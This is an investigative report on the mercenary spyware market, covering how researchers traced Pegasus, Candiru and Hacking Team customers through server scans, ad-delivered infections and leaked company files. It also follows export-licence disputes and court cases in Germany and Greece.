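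The lab has not published these fingerprints. Anyone who had them could list the servers of every Pegasus customer, including police forces pursuing genuine criminals. As with the private lists of phone traces, outsiders cannot repeat the search.

### The Pegasus scan of 2016 to 2018

Over two years the lab found 1,091 internet addresses that matched its fingerprints, and 1,014 domain names that pointed to them. It sorted most of these into 36 groups using a technique it called Athena, whose details it also kept private. It believes each group belonged to one operator, meaning one NSO customer, though some may have been demonstration or test systems.

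Some domain names suggested whom an operator wanted to deceive. One group used French names with political themes, such as "nouveau president". To find out where the infected phones were, the lab used the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. An infected phone regularly looks up the name of its command server, usually through its internet provider's DNS server. The provider's server stores the answer for perhaps five minutes in case another customer asks for it. An outsider can sometimes check whether the answer is still stored. If it is, someone on that provider's network probably looked up the name within the last few minutes.

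The lab made such checks through about 38,000 intermediary machines around the world, excluding mainland China. It counted an infection only after repeated hits on both of the names it believed an operator used to control phones, because a stored name could have come from a curious researcher's lookup or the lab's own query. It based this belief on events in August 2018. After Amnesty and the lab published new findings, most Pegasus domains went offline, but each operator usually kept two running for a while, presumably so that infected phones could collect new instructions.

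The lab also ran tests with random names that nobody else had any reason to look up. Any hit on one of these was a false alarm, and the researchers adjusted their filters until none were left. This was a sensible precaution, but filters tuned to pass a test may do less well on new data.

The result was a list of 45 countries with suspected infections. The lab's summary connects them to 33 of the 36 operators, whereas its regional tables list suspected infections for only 27. Six of the other nine had none, and the lab had too little information to judge the remaining three. At least ten operators seemed to be watching phones in more than one country. These examples show how much the evidence varied:

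| Lab's name for the operator | Clue to its focus | Suspected infections |
|---|---|---|
| KINGDOM | Saudi Arabia | 12 countries, including Canada, France and Britain |
| BLACKBIRD | None | Nine countries, including Greece, Yemen and the United States |
| PRICKLYPEAR | Mexico | Mexico and Arizona |
| REDLIONS | Political names in French | Togo |
| TURUL | Hungary | None found |
| SUPERSIZE | None, despite 118 domain names | Inconclusive traces in Israel and Bahrain |

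The lab had other evidence about KINGDOM, which it held responsible for targeting an Amnesty employee and a Saudi activist abroad. For TURUL, the domain names may have been more informative than the DNS records. Three years later, Amnesty published traces of Pegasus attacks on two Hungarian journalists' phones.

The DNS method locates a phone by its DNS server, which may be in a different country. Someone in Riyadh who uses a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, may appear to be in Amsterdam. Satellite connections can have the same effect. Roaming can too, because mobile networks often route a traveller's data through the home country. A Moroccan phone in Paris might therefore appear to be in Morocco on mobile data and in France on hotel wifi.

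The method can also miss infections. The lab did not know what share of DNS lookups it could observe and thought it might have missed some countries entirely, so an operator that seemed to spy only at home could have had targets abroad. The lab called its map a guide for further investigation rather than "ironclad evidence".

NSO replied that the list was wrong because it did not operate in many of the countries named. The lab answered that it had listed the places where infected phones seemed to be, and that many of those countries would not be NSO customers. NSO also said it had designed Pegasus not to work in the United States, but in 2016 the lab had infected its own test phone there using the link sent to Mansoor. Lookout, a mobile security company, could not confirm every country on the list, but it told Vice it had detected more than 100 Pegasus infections around the world.

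The scan is therefore fairly good evidence that somebody was using Pegasus, and weaker evidence of where they were using it. Each group of servers also implies a sale, although investigators have to guess the buyer from the targets and domain names. The scan provided no information about licences, so investigators could not use it to test NSO's claim that it strictly followed export control laws.

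In 2014 the lab had made a similar map of Hacking Team's customers, which outsiders could later check against leaked company files. Security companies now trace spyware servers too. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, identified eight groups of servers running Candiru's spyware and judged that five were very likely still active, including ones associated with Hungary and Saudi Arabia. Some operators managed their victim-facing servers directly, while others connected through intermediary machines or the anonymity network Tor, which makes those operators harder to trace.

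Server evidence can also identify an attack when nobody has found spyware on the target's device. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a link over WhatsApp from an unknown number. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) identifies it as an attempted Predator attack, partly because of how the server behind the link behaved.

### Spyware delivered through advertisements

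In October 2026, a similar fingerprint helped expose a method of infection that nobody had publicly documented in use. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* concerns the Israeli companies Candiru, whose spyware had also turned up in the Catalan cases, and Discover-Tech, which presented itself as an ordinary buyer of online advertising. Confiant, a New York advertising security company, published a parallel investigation.

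Most targeted ads are sold in automatic auctions that take a fraction of a second. Bidders receive information about the device that will show the ad, sometimes including its location, so a buyer can bid to show an ad to one particular person. An ad can also contain code that runs while it is on the screen. The researchers found that Discover-Tech's ads, often for ordinary products such as phones and earbuds, could connect a chosen device to Candiru's servers without the owner clicking on anything.

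The case began when security staff at the news network Al Jazeera noticed the intrusion and called in the lab, according to *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera's Computers* (Eldin, 2026), an angry personal account by a former Al Jazeera journalist. The network's logs contained a repeated sequence in which a device contacted Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that checked the device, then a Candiru command server. The researchers also recovered a program file from one compromised Windows computer. It contained the addresses of command servers, which matched the fingerprint they already had for Candiru.

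Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, reports that Discover-Tech had left the source code of its advertising platform, Controlium, exposed to the public, along with login records and nearly four billion bidding records. The researchers inferred from material like this that some Controlium accounts belonged to Candiru and others to Bindecy and Intelos. Neither Discover-Tech nor any of these three companies answered the lab's questions by its deadline.

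Discover-Tech's owners and directors also had links to the spyware industry. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* names Eric Banoun, a director from 2020 to 2025, who had co-founded two surveillance firms closely affiliated with NSO and Intellexa. One shareholder was a company linked to Sara Hamou, who had managed Intellexa's corporate network. These connections make it harder to believe that Discover-Tech was an advertising agency whose customers deceived it. They would prove little on their own, since people can change industries. The logs are much stronger evidence.

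Citizen Lab has "high confidence" that Candiru's spyware infected devices at Al Jazeera, but the number of infections is less certain. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, describes infected devices used by at least 45 journalists. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* makes the safer claim that at least 45 devices were targeted, and says this is not a count of confirmed infections.

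The ads reached far more people. The lab traced them to more than 120,000 websites and 75,000 apps, and to networks belonging to NATO and dozens of government agencies and international organisations. An ad appearing on a NATO computer does not prove that anyone hacked the computer. Satter (2026), in *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say*, reports that Confiant could tie only a tiny fraction of Discover-Tech's ads to Candiru.

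The documented attacks on Al Jazeera took place in 2024 and 2025, so this use of advertisements went unreported for close to two years at least. It may have gone on for much longer. Discover-Tech registered as a company in March 2020, and Google and IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, listed it as an approved vendor for almost six years before removing it in early October 2026.

Leaked Intellexa files had already described a product called Aladdin that was supposed to infect phones through ads, according to CyberInsider. Citizen Lab had also studied Cobwebs Technologies, which sells surveillance based on advertising data, for *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) and came to believe that another of the company's products could help put malware on devices. Evidence of such an infection actually happening came only from a victim with good network logs.

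The Discover-Tech investigation is strong evidence that the spyware was used and that Candiru and Discover-Tech worked together. The lab did not name the government behind the attack, so the sale to the final customer is still unknown. It is also unclear whether anyone held an export licence. The Wassenaar control covers systems specially designed to deliver intrusion software, so Controlium may have needed a licence.

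### Following companies, contracts and shipments

Candiru's business has changed owners and names, which is one reason investigators read company registers. It started in 2014 and later became Saito Tech. In 2021 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports and other transactions. The Record's *Active infrastructure for Candiru spyware linked to Hungary, Saudi Arabia* cites an Israeli press report that an American firm, Integrity Partners, bought Candiru's assets for $30 million and moved them and the staff to a new company, avoiding the US restrictions. The business now operates as Integrity Labs.

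Blacklisting a spyware firm can lose its effect when the firm's people and software move to another firm. Corporate registers often record when a firm was founded, who runs it and who owns it, so researchers can look for the same people at other firms. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* identifies a company that its analysts suspect is part of Candiru's network. The company was founded around the time of Candiru's sale, so the analysts think it may have played a role in the deal, though the timing could be a coincidence.

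Other business records can help to show who supplied whom, though each has gaps:

| Record | What it can reveal | Use | Sale | Licence status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | Directors, owners and founding dates | No | Only links between companies | No |
| Procurement documents | Buyer, seller, price and contract dates | No, only the intention | Yes, if a contract was signed | Only if the papers mention a licence |
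| Customs data | Equipment that crossed a border, its sender and recipient | No | Suggests a delivery | Usually not |
| Flight records | Where an aircraft went and when | No | Only with other evidence | No |

Procurement papers are the most direct evidence of a sale, but police and intelligence agencies often keep them secret or buy through an intermediary. A tender for a "lawful interception system" may also not name the product. Customs data is useful for tracing physical goods, such as servers or a van full of interception equipment, but not software sent over the internet. A flight record shows that a plane landed, but an investigator needs another source to learn who or what was on board.

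These records are more convincing together. Suppose a ministry signed a contract with a spyware company's subsidiary, a crate of servers arrived in the capital a month later, and a new group of spyware domains then appeared with names in the local language. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation for all three. But an outsider would not know whether the exporting government had approved the deal unless it said so, as Greece did over Predator exports to Madagascar.

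The digital rights organisation SMEX (2025) combined news reports, court documents, leaks and corporate records to catalogue spyware in West Asia and North Africa. It found that four suppliers appear to be the most active there: NSO, Intellexa with its affiliate Cytrox, Candiru, and Cellebrite, which is best known for tools that extract data from seized phones. This ranking covers only known activity. Investigators have studied NSO for a decade, and the catalogue omits any company they have not discovered.

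### The Atlantic Council's market map

The largest published map of this kind comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) covers 435 entities in 42 countries. That is about ten times SIPRI's count of spyware makers, mainly because the map also includes the investors, suppliers, holding companies, subsidiaries and individuals connected to them.

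Being on this map means that an entity is connected to the spyware market. It does not mean that the entity broke a rule or that anyone misused a product. A pension fund's investment manager, for example, may know very little about what a company in the portfolio sells. The map is still useful to a government considering sanctions because it can show which firms share an owner and where the money came from.

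The second edition, *Mythical Beasts* (Messieh, 2025), assesses how the market changed over the following year. A company that is new to the map may have just opened, or researchers may have only now found its registration papers, so a higher total could mean either a bigger market or better research. The map is evidence of ownership and business relationships, and in some cases of supply, but it cannot show whether a government used the software or whether an export had a licence.

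## What leaks from spyware companies revealed

Company registers can show who owns a spyware maker, but the company's own files show which agencies buy from it and what they pay. Outsiders have obtained large collections of such files from Gamma in 2014, Hacking Team in 2015 and Intellexa, whose documents journalists published in December 2025. The Hacking Team collection is the best test of outside investigators' work, because the Citizen Lab had published a list of the company's suspected customers well before the real list leaked.

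### The Hacking Team breach

On 5 July 2015, somebody took over Hacking Team's Twitter account and posted links to about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal data. Hacking Team had around 40 employees in Milan and sold governments spyware called Remote Control System (RCS). The files included emails, contracts, invoices, client lists and the source code for RCS. *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (Engadget, 2015) reports that they also included staff credentials and secret encryption keys. *How spy agencies around the world used this company's software* (Vanian, 2015) reports that WikiLeaks made more than a million of the emails searchable.

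A hacker calling themselves Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility for the Hacking Team break-in. Fisher had already broken into Gamma, whose FinFisher spyware inspired the name. In 2016 Fisher published a guide to the break-in, which had started with a previously unknown flaw in a network device. Nobody has publicly established who Fisher is. Hacking Team suspected that former employees had helped. The journalist Joseph Menn has suggested a Russian connection, which Fisher denies.

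A Hacking Team employee wrote on Twitter that the archive contained a virus and false information. But the company's spokesman soon treated the data as genuine, telling reporters that there was no evidence "in this 400GB of data" that the company had broken any law. People with knowledge of the company also told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the files were real.

The files also listed customers' internet addresses. The range for Colombia, as given in Security Affairs' *Deep dive into attribution trove of Hacking Team*, matches an address the Citizen Lab published in 2014. This match is weaker evidence of the files' authenticity than it looks, since a forger could have copied the address from the lab's report.

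### Customers, prices and licences

A spreadsheet from May 2015 seems to list all of Hacking Team's government clients. Motherboard counted 23 intelligence agencies, 30 law enforcement agencies and 11 bodies labelled "other", with a few left unlabelled. Total revenue from these clients was €40,059,308. According to Vanian, South Korea's intelligence chief gave a higher figure, 97 agencies in 35 countries.

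Customers paid for a number of licences, and each licence let them infect one device. Morocco had 2,300, Saudi Arabia 1,250 and the United Arab Emirates 1,115, but most customers had fewer than 100. The spreadsheet's total is 6,550, but the number of victims could be lower, because customers tended to buy as many licences as they thought they might need and may not have used them all. It could also be higher, because some entries are blank, and an Italian police force and two intelligence agencies had "unlimited" licences.

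Hacking Team's largest single buyer was Chile's investigations police, which paid about €2.3 million. Most agencies also paid an annual maintenance fee, typically between €30,000 and €160,000. Mexico spent more than any other country, through 14 federal and state contracts, according to AS/COA's *Hacking Team's Reach in the Americas*. Hacking Team sold to American agencies through a front company and code-named the FBI "KATIE" and the Drug Enforcement Administration "PHOEBE".

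The emails also cover deals that never happened or were still under discussion, which anyone counting customers has to separate from completed sales. The Intercept's *Hacking Team Emails Expose Proposed Death Squad Deal, Secret U.K. Sales Push* (2015) describes how London's Metropolitan Police came close to a £385,000 purchase before halting it in May 2014. In May 2015 a company representative went to Dhaka to demonstrate RCS to Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, which Human Rights Watch has called a "death squad".

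### What the company knew about misuse

In October 2012, the Citizen Lab reported that someone had used RCS against the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, four years before he received the Pegasus link. The code contained the letters "RCS". Eric Rabe, Hacking Team's spokesman, proposed telling the press that the initials "could mean anything". But a developer at the company privately confirmed the lab's finding, writing that the malware had come from "our old demo server".

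In 2014 and again in March 2015, the Citizen Lab reported RCS attacks on Ethiopian journalists working in the United States. The Intercept (2015) found from leaked emails that after the second report, Hacking Team suspended the account of its customer, Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency, and asked it for an explanation. The agency replied that its target, the managing director of an exile television network, was "one of the top leaders of a terrorist organization, not a journalist". The agency had defended its choice of target in writing, so nobody had to infer which government was responsible.

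Hacking Team's chief operating officer concluded that the Ethiopians seemed to be complying with their own law. Its operations chief wanted to close the account because the Ethiopians' "reckless and clumsy usage" had exposed the product, but he added that "700k is a relevant sum". The executives restored the service and offered a new contract with more training.

The company had told the public that an outside panel reviewed its sales and could veto them. EFF, an American digital rights group, learned from the emails that the panel was a single law firm, Bird & Bird, and that some sales went ahead without its review.

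### The sale to Sudan

Hacking Team signed a contract with Sudan on 29 June 2012. ITPro's *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'* cites an invoice of 5 September that refers to the contract. Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service paid €960,000 in two equal instalments and received 240 licences. In January 2014, a Hacking Team engineer training the agency's officers complained that 90 per cent of them had trouble even typing a username.

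The following month the Citizen Lab named Sudan as a suspected user. Privacy International, a London campaign group, then asked the UN panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Sudan to investigate. The panel wrote to Hacking Team in June 2014, and the company ignored the letter for months. On 24 November the company cut off Sudan's service.

In January 2015 Hacking Team told the panel that it was not currently selling to Sudan, which was true by then. When the panel asked about earlier sales, the company replied that the question was outside the panel's remit because RCS was not a weapon, and that past business was confidential. Privately, a lawyer advising the company compared the firm to someone selling sandwiches to Sudan. The chief operating officer wrote that "we absolutely need to avoid being mentioned in these documents".

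The panel asked five times whether the company had ever done business with Sudan. Its last letter set a deadline of 30 June 2015. Five days later, the contract and invoices were online.

The UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2016), completed in December 2015, confirmed the sale and classed the software as military equipment. It also concluded that Hacking Team had "certainly obstructed" the panel's work and so had failed to comply with Security Council resolution 2200. The panel used "certain" only for findings in which it had more than 99 per cent confidence.

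It is harder to show that the sale itself was illegal:

- **UN arms embargo.** This covers the Darfur region, and suppliers can legally send weapons to the rest of Sudan, as the Small Arms Survey explains. The buyer of RCS was in Khartoum. In March 2015 the panel had written only that the software "may potentially" fall under the embargo, wording that the Council on Foreign Relations called less than definitive.
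- **EU arms embargo.** This covers all of Sudan, but it is generally understood to mean goods on the EU's military list. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* points out that RCS was not on that list. EU governments could also block unlisted dual-use goods meant for military use in an embargoed country, and an exporter who suspected such a use had to report it. Whether an intelligence service's spyware counts as military use is open to argument.
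- **Export control on intrusion software.** The Wassenaar states agreed on this in December 2013, and the EU applied it from 1 January 2015. By then Hacking Team had already cut Sudan off.

EFF called the sale a violation of the UN embargo. In its summary, the panel accused Hacking Team of obstruction but did not list the sale among the embargo violations. The invoice proved that the company had sold spyware to Sudan and had given evasive answers about it, but it could not show which rules applied.

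### Italy and the export licence

Italy had tried to restrict Hacking Team before the breach. In March 2014 Privacy International learned that the company had received more than €1 million in public financing. The group wrote to the Ministry of Economic Development and over 100 members of parliament, citing the Citizen Lab's evidence, and asked the government to use an existing catch-all power over unlisted exports. That autumn the ministry used the power to freeze all of the company's exports, citing possible "internal repression and violations of human rights".

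David Vincenzetti, the chief executive, warned colleagues that the company had about €2 million and was spending €500,000 a month. The company asked its Italian state customers for help, including the Carabinieri (the military police) and the prime minister's office, as well as its investors, including Milan's regional government. Senior military officials intervened with the ministry, which lifted the freeze in November.

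Officials had first proposed approving each deal separately, but after the lobbying they began negotiating a "global licence" that would let Hacking Team export to all the Wassenaar states. Once it had agreed to follow the new export rules, the company said it no longer needed its outside panel.

The emails show a conflict of interest that would have been hard to see from outside. Italy was both the licensing authority and Hacking Team's second-largest market, and some agencies that used the company's spyware lobbied on its behalf.

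In spring 2016, about nine months after the breach, the Italian authorities revoked Hacking Team's global licence, so the company needed special permission to sell outside Europe. The timing suggests that the leak contributed to this decision, but doesn't prove it. Hacking Team survived until another Italian firm bought it in 2019 and turned it into Memento Labs. In October 2025 the head of Memento confirmed that investigators had caught a government customer using the company's malware.

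### How good was the server evidence?

Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team’s “Untraceable” Spyware* (2014), published 17 months before the breach, lists 21 governments that the lab suspected of current or past RCS use. The researchers identified most of them by following chains of relay servers to the machines where the stolen data seemed to end up.

To compare the lab's list with the leaked files, I count each country once, even if several of its agencies bought RCS. A country is a customer if the files record sales to at least one of its government bodies, so demonstrations and unsuccessful bids don't count. I credit the lab for naming a country even if it did not name the agency. The Intercept's list of customers, ranked by sales, contains 35 countries.

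All 21 of the lab's suspects are among the 35, so the lab made no false accusations. Its recall, the share of all real cases it found, was 60 per cent. It missed Bahrain, Chile, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Luxembourg, Mongolia, Russia, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, the United States and Vietnam.

Other ways of counting give different results. Chile, Honduras, Switzerland and Vietnam made their first purchases in 2014, probably too late for the lab to find them. Oman, Panama and the United Arab Emirates are on the lab's list but have no server in its table of endpoints; the lab identified them mainly from spyware samples or from the people targeted. EFF counted at least 38 government users in the leak, and Privacy International counted at least 45 buyer countries.

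| What is counted | Customers | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with recorded sales | 35 | 21 | 60% |
| The same, without first-time buyers in 2014 | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Countries with recorded sales, using listed endpoints only | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| EFF's minimum count | 38 | 21 | 55% |
| Privacy International's minimum count | 45 | 21 | 47% |

I think 60 per cent is the best single figure because it is based on a published list of completed sales. Some longer lists seem to include prospective customers. Engadget's list includes Syria, for example, but the emails quoted by The Intercept show only a sales approach there in 2011.

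The lab was better at finding large customers than those that hardly used the product. The 21 countries it identified account for about three-quarters of the revenue in the leaked client list. Among the customers that hardly used RCS, the US Army bought it but then had no money to set up a server, so there was nothing for a scan to detect. Some other agencies apparently bought RCS as a backup for their own tools.

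Citizen Lab (2015) said the leak had confirmed all 21 countries it had named. This is impressive, especially since Hacking Team advertised RCS as "untraceable". But the sample is small. Even if each suspicion had a 13 per cent chance of being wrong, the lab would have got all 21 right about one time in twenty.

The result also depends on how Hacking Team ran its servers. The same customer's servers often returned identical security certificates, and some used old software that revealed when they were sending data. A more careful company might have hidden more of its customers. The 60 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to NSO or Paragon, and working out recall for them would require a full list of their customers.

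Identifying a country as a spyware user also doesn't show how many of the victims investigators find. The lab could identify Morocco as a user from a single server, but Morocco had licences for 2,300 devices. The number of publicly known RCS victims was far smaller than the number of licences sold, although nobody knows how many licences customers used.

### The FinFisher files

In August 2014, Fisher published about 40 gigabytes of Gamma's files, including client and price lists, source code, support documents and information on how well FinFisher worked.

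FinFisher remained in use after the leak. Citizen Lab's *Pay No Attention to the Server Behind the Proxy* (2015), published 14 months later, reported more FinFisher servers, in more countries, than the lab had ever detected before. The lab found likely government users in 32 countries and identified ten of the agencies. The increase may partly reflect better scanning, so it doesn't prove that sales grew after the leak.

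The Hacking Team files helped with this work, according to Motherboard's *Researchers Find ‘Impossible to Trace’ Spyware in 32 Countries*. Governments often bought from both companies, so one company's correspondence could help researchers recognise the other's customers.

### The Pegasus Project

The leak behind the Pegasus Project of July 2021 contained much less information. It was a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, without names, contracts or emails. Forbidden Stories and Amnesty obtained the list and shared it with their media partners, but did not reveal its source. They believed the numbers belonged to people NSO's customers had selected as persons of interest. Reporters identified more than 1,000 of the owners, in over 50 countries.

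A number on the list did not mean that anyone had hacked the phone, so Amnesty's Security Lab examined 67 of the listed phones. It found that Pegasus had infected 23 and that someone had tried to infect another 14. The results for the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

The 37 phones with traces make up 55 per cent of those examined, but this percentage can't be applied to the whole list because the phones came from people whom reporters could identify and who agreed to hand them over. Most were probably journalists, activists or others with reason to worry. Pegasus may also have infected some of the 30 inconclusive phones, especially the Android ones.

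NSO denied that this was a list of Pegasus targets and suggested that the numbers might come from a network lookup service, which anyone can use to check whether a phone is reachable. It called the figure of 50,000 exaggerated, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said its customers had not had that many targets in the company's history.

The journalists replied that they had never claimed all 50,000 phones were hacked. They also pointed out that on several phones, Pegasus activity began minutes or even seconds after the number's time stamp on the list. That timing would be very unlikely if the list had nothing to do with Pegasus. NSO's explanation is compatible with the journalists', since an operator might well check that a phone is reachable before attacking it. The evidence for a connection is strong, but it doesn't show that every number on the list was a Pegasus target, or which government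 selected each one.

### The Intellexa files

In December 2025 the Greek outlet Inside Story, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* and the Swiss-based WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on leaked material from Intellexa, the maker of Predator. The material included internal documents, sales brochures and training videos. Amnesty's Security Lab analysed it in *To Catch a Predator*.

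The most revealing item was a 2023 training video in which Intellexa staff used TeamViewer, an ordinary program for controlling computers remotely, to connect to customers' Predator systems. At least ten customers were listed under code names. When someone asked whether the system on the screen was a test environment, the instructor said it belonged to a live customer. The video also showed attempts to infect real targets.

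The video shows that in 2023 Intellexa staff could see whom at least some of their customers were spying on, although spyware companies often say they can't see this. It doesn't establish how often staff looked, whether the customers had agreed to each connection, or whether other companies have similar access. But it gives licensing officials a good reason to ask vendors exactly what their support staff can see.

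Amnesty could compare the material with its own earlier research on Predator's servers and attacks. This is a better test of authenticity than asking Intellexa, which had an interest in denying that the material was real. But a match can confirm only the details that outsiders already knew, and the most valuable parts of a leak are often the ones that nobody else can check.

### Stolen files as evidence

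A genuine leak can still mislead, because the thief may leave out files or slip a forged page in among thousands of real ones. In the Sudan case, the contract, invoices and internal emails were consistent with each other and with the server that the Citizen Lab had already found. A single email without such support would deserve much less trust.

Whoever broke into Gamma and Hacking Team also committed a crime. A university laboratory or UN panel could not have ordered the break-ins, but it could study the leaked material. In 2019 Fisher offered hackers up to $100,000 for politically motivated leaks, and later claimed to have paid $10,000 for emails from the Chilean military. Such rewards might produce more evidence, but they also encourage people to break into organisations that have done nothing wrong.

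Leaks can also harm bystanders. Business Insider's *Hacked security company's documents show a laundry list of questionable clients* reports that the Hacking Team files exposed employees' personal information. The files also contained a working exploit for Adobe's Flash software, which millions of people used. Until Adobe issued a fix on 8 July, any criminal who downloaded the archive could use the exploit against people who had nothing to do with spyware. Police forces also had to worry about their investigations, because Hacking Team asked all its customers to stop using RCS. When Fisher hacked a Catalan police union the following year, the leak included the home addresses and bank details of more than 5,000 officers.

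Nobody can rely on a leak arriving in time. The Sudanese contract was three years old when it leaked, and Sudan had lost its service seven months before that. The Citizen Lab had named Sudan 17 months before the leak, on weaker evidence but while the account was still open.

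## What happened after abuses were exposed

Hacking Team itself cut off Sudan while a UN panel was asking questions. More often, a company kept selling until a prosecutor, ministry or judge intervened. These officials needed evidence that no forensic laboratory could provide, such as contracts, licensing files and phone company records, and they usually took years to get it.

### FinFisher in Germany

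In the summer of 2017, supporters of Turkey's main opposition party marched from Ankara to Istanbul to protest against the government. A fake website for the march, advertised on Twitter, offered visitors an Android app that was really FinSpy, spyware made by the Munich company FinFisher. Access Now published an analysis of the app in May 2018.

This was good evidence of misuse, but unlicensed export was easier to prosecute in Germany. FinFisher had needed a licence to sell FinSpy to Turkey since the start of 2015, when the EU began applying its control on intrusion software. The app's code could show who had written it, but not whether Germany had approved a sale.

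The German government told parliament that it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since the licensing rule took effect. In December 2019 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, concluded from a comparison of 28 FinSpy samples that FinFisher had built the Turkish one after the rule took effect. Even so, the company might have supplied the software legally from a country that required no licence.

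Four organisations had by then filed a criminal complaint in Munich: the Society for Civil Rights, Reporters Without Borders Germany, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and the news site netzpolitik.org. In October 2020, fifteen months after the complaint, investigators searched 15 offices and homes in Germany and Romania. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with exporting surveillance technology without a licence. The prosecutors alleged that in January 2015, within weeks of the new rule, FinFisher had agreed to sell Turkey's intelligence service a system for about €5 million.

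Outsiders had no way to obtain that contract, but their analysis gave prosecutors, who had the power to search, a reason to look for one. Prosecutors moved to seize money they believed came from illegal sales, and in early 2022, before they brought the charges, FinFisher filed for insolvency and stopped trading. The charges concern only the sale, so even a conviction would not establish who attacked the marchers.

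### Predator in Greece

In spring 2022 the Citizen Lab found traces of Predator on the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek financial journalist. The spyware had been there for about ten weeks in 2021. That summer, technicians at the European Parliament found that someone had also sent a Predator link to Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the centre-left party PASOK, who had not opened it.

It then emerged that EYP, the national intelligence service, had been tapping both men's calls by conventional means. The government denied that any state body had used Predator. But the head of EYP and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their jobs over the affair (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026).

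Evidence from two phones could not show how large the operation was. Greece's data protection authority was able to identify 87 targets because the attackers had sent their links by text message and the authority had the power to demand records of those messages. More than two dozen of the targets had also been under EYP surveillance, which strongly suggests that the two operations were connected. Prosecutors at the Supreme Court nevertheless concluded in July 2024 that no state agency was involved with Predator, and shelved that part of the case.

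In December 2022, Greece's foreign ministry confirmed to *The New York Times* that it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar a year earlier. Unlike FinFisher, Intellexa had a license, so if Madagascar's government used Predator against its critics, that would be misuse of a legally exported product.

On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people over the attacks in Greece. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four were Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence who founded Intellexa, and his associates Sara Hamou, Felix Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos. The court found them guilty of hacking into devices, misusing personal data and violating the confidentiality of private communications. Each was sentenced to a total of 126 years and eight months, according to *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές*, a report of a radio interview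 with the victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses. They would serve eight years at most, and they remain free until a higher court hears their appeal, which is scheduled for 11 December 2026.

The court did not establish who had ordered the surveillance. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *"Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası*, the lawyer Kesses announced in July 2026 that he had obtained a statement in which Dilian told an Israeli court that he sold the spyware to Greek state authorities. Dilian has an obvious motive for saying so, since a lawful sale to a government would shift the blame to the buyer, but he is also one of the few people who would know.

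Two opposition parties asked the courts to act on the statement, as Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026) reports. Kesses, who represents Koukakis, asked the Supreme Court prosecutors to reopen the shelved file, according to Κοντοπούλου's *Νέο αίτημα στον Άρειο Πάγο για ανάσυρση από το αρχείο της υπόθεσης* (2026). In a later interview, Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026), he also said that Intellexa staff left digital traces in a classified document about cooperation between two secret services, and that a company vehicle was inside one of EYP's most secret sites. Kesses is partisan, but a prosecutor with access to EYP's records could check both claims.

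Prosecutors have been reluctant to pursue this. *Μηνυτήρια αναφορά κατά των Ταλ Ντίλιαν, Φέλιξ Μπίτζιου, Ιωάννη Λαβράνου* (Παπαδομανωλάκης, 2026) reported that a serving senior EYP officer, himself a Predator victim, filed a complaint against the four convicted executives on 1 September. Eleven weeks later, the Supreme Court prosecutor's office shelved an EYP officer's complaint of espionage, according to *Υποκλοπές* (Κοντοπούλου, 2026).

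Other courts have been more active. The Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, has told EYP to produce its whole file on the tapping of Koukakis. If EYP has destroyed the file, it must say on whose orders. The court also wants to know why the tapping ended when Koukakis asked the communications privacy authority in August 2020 whether anyone was listening to him. Eight victims are suing Intellexa and people linked to it for about €1 million each. The hearing is set for 7 April 2027 (Ντάφλος, *Predator*, 2026), almost six years after the attack on Koukakis's phone.

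Grigoris Dimitriadis, the prime minister's nephew and former aide, has twice sued the same journalist who covered the affair. Simits (2026) reports in *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide’s second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist* that an Athens court threw out the second claim in July. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a lawsuit that aims to silence a critic.

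### American listings and sanctions

The fastest official response came from the United States, whose companies had not made the spyware. On 3 November 2021, less than four months after the Pegasus Project, the US Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru to its Entity List. The department said the two companies had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which had used it against officials, journalists, activists and others.

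A supplier needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and the department normally refuses. The listing does not freeze the company's money or forbid other governments from buying from it. The department did not have to prove anything in court before listing the company. It did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much it relied on laboratories and how much on American intelligence.

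The listing hurt NSO. Within weeks the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped its plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. Candiru's business got round its own listing by moving to a new company under American ownership.

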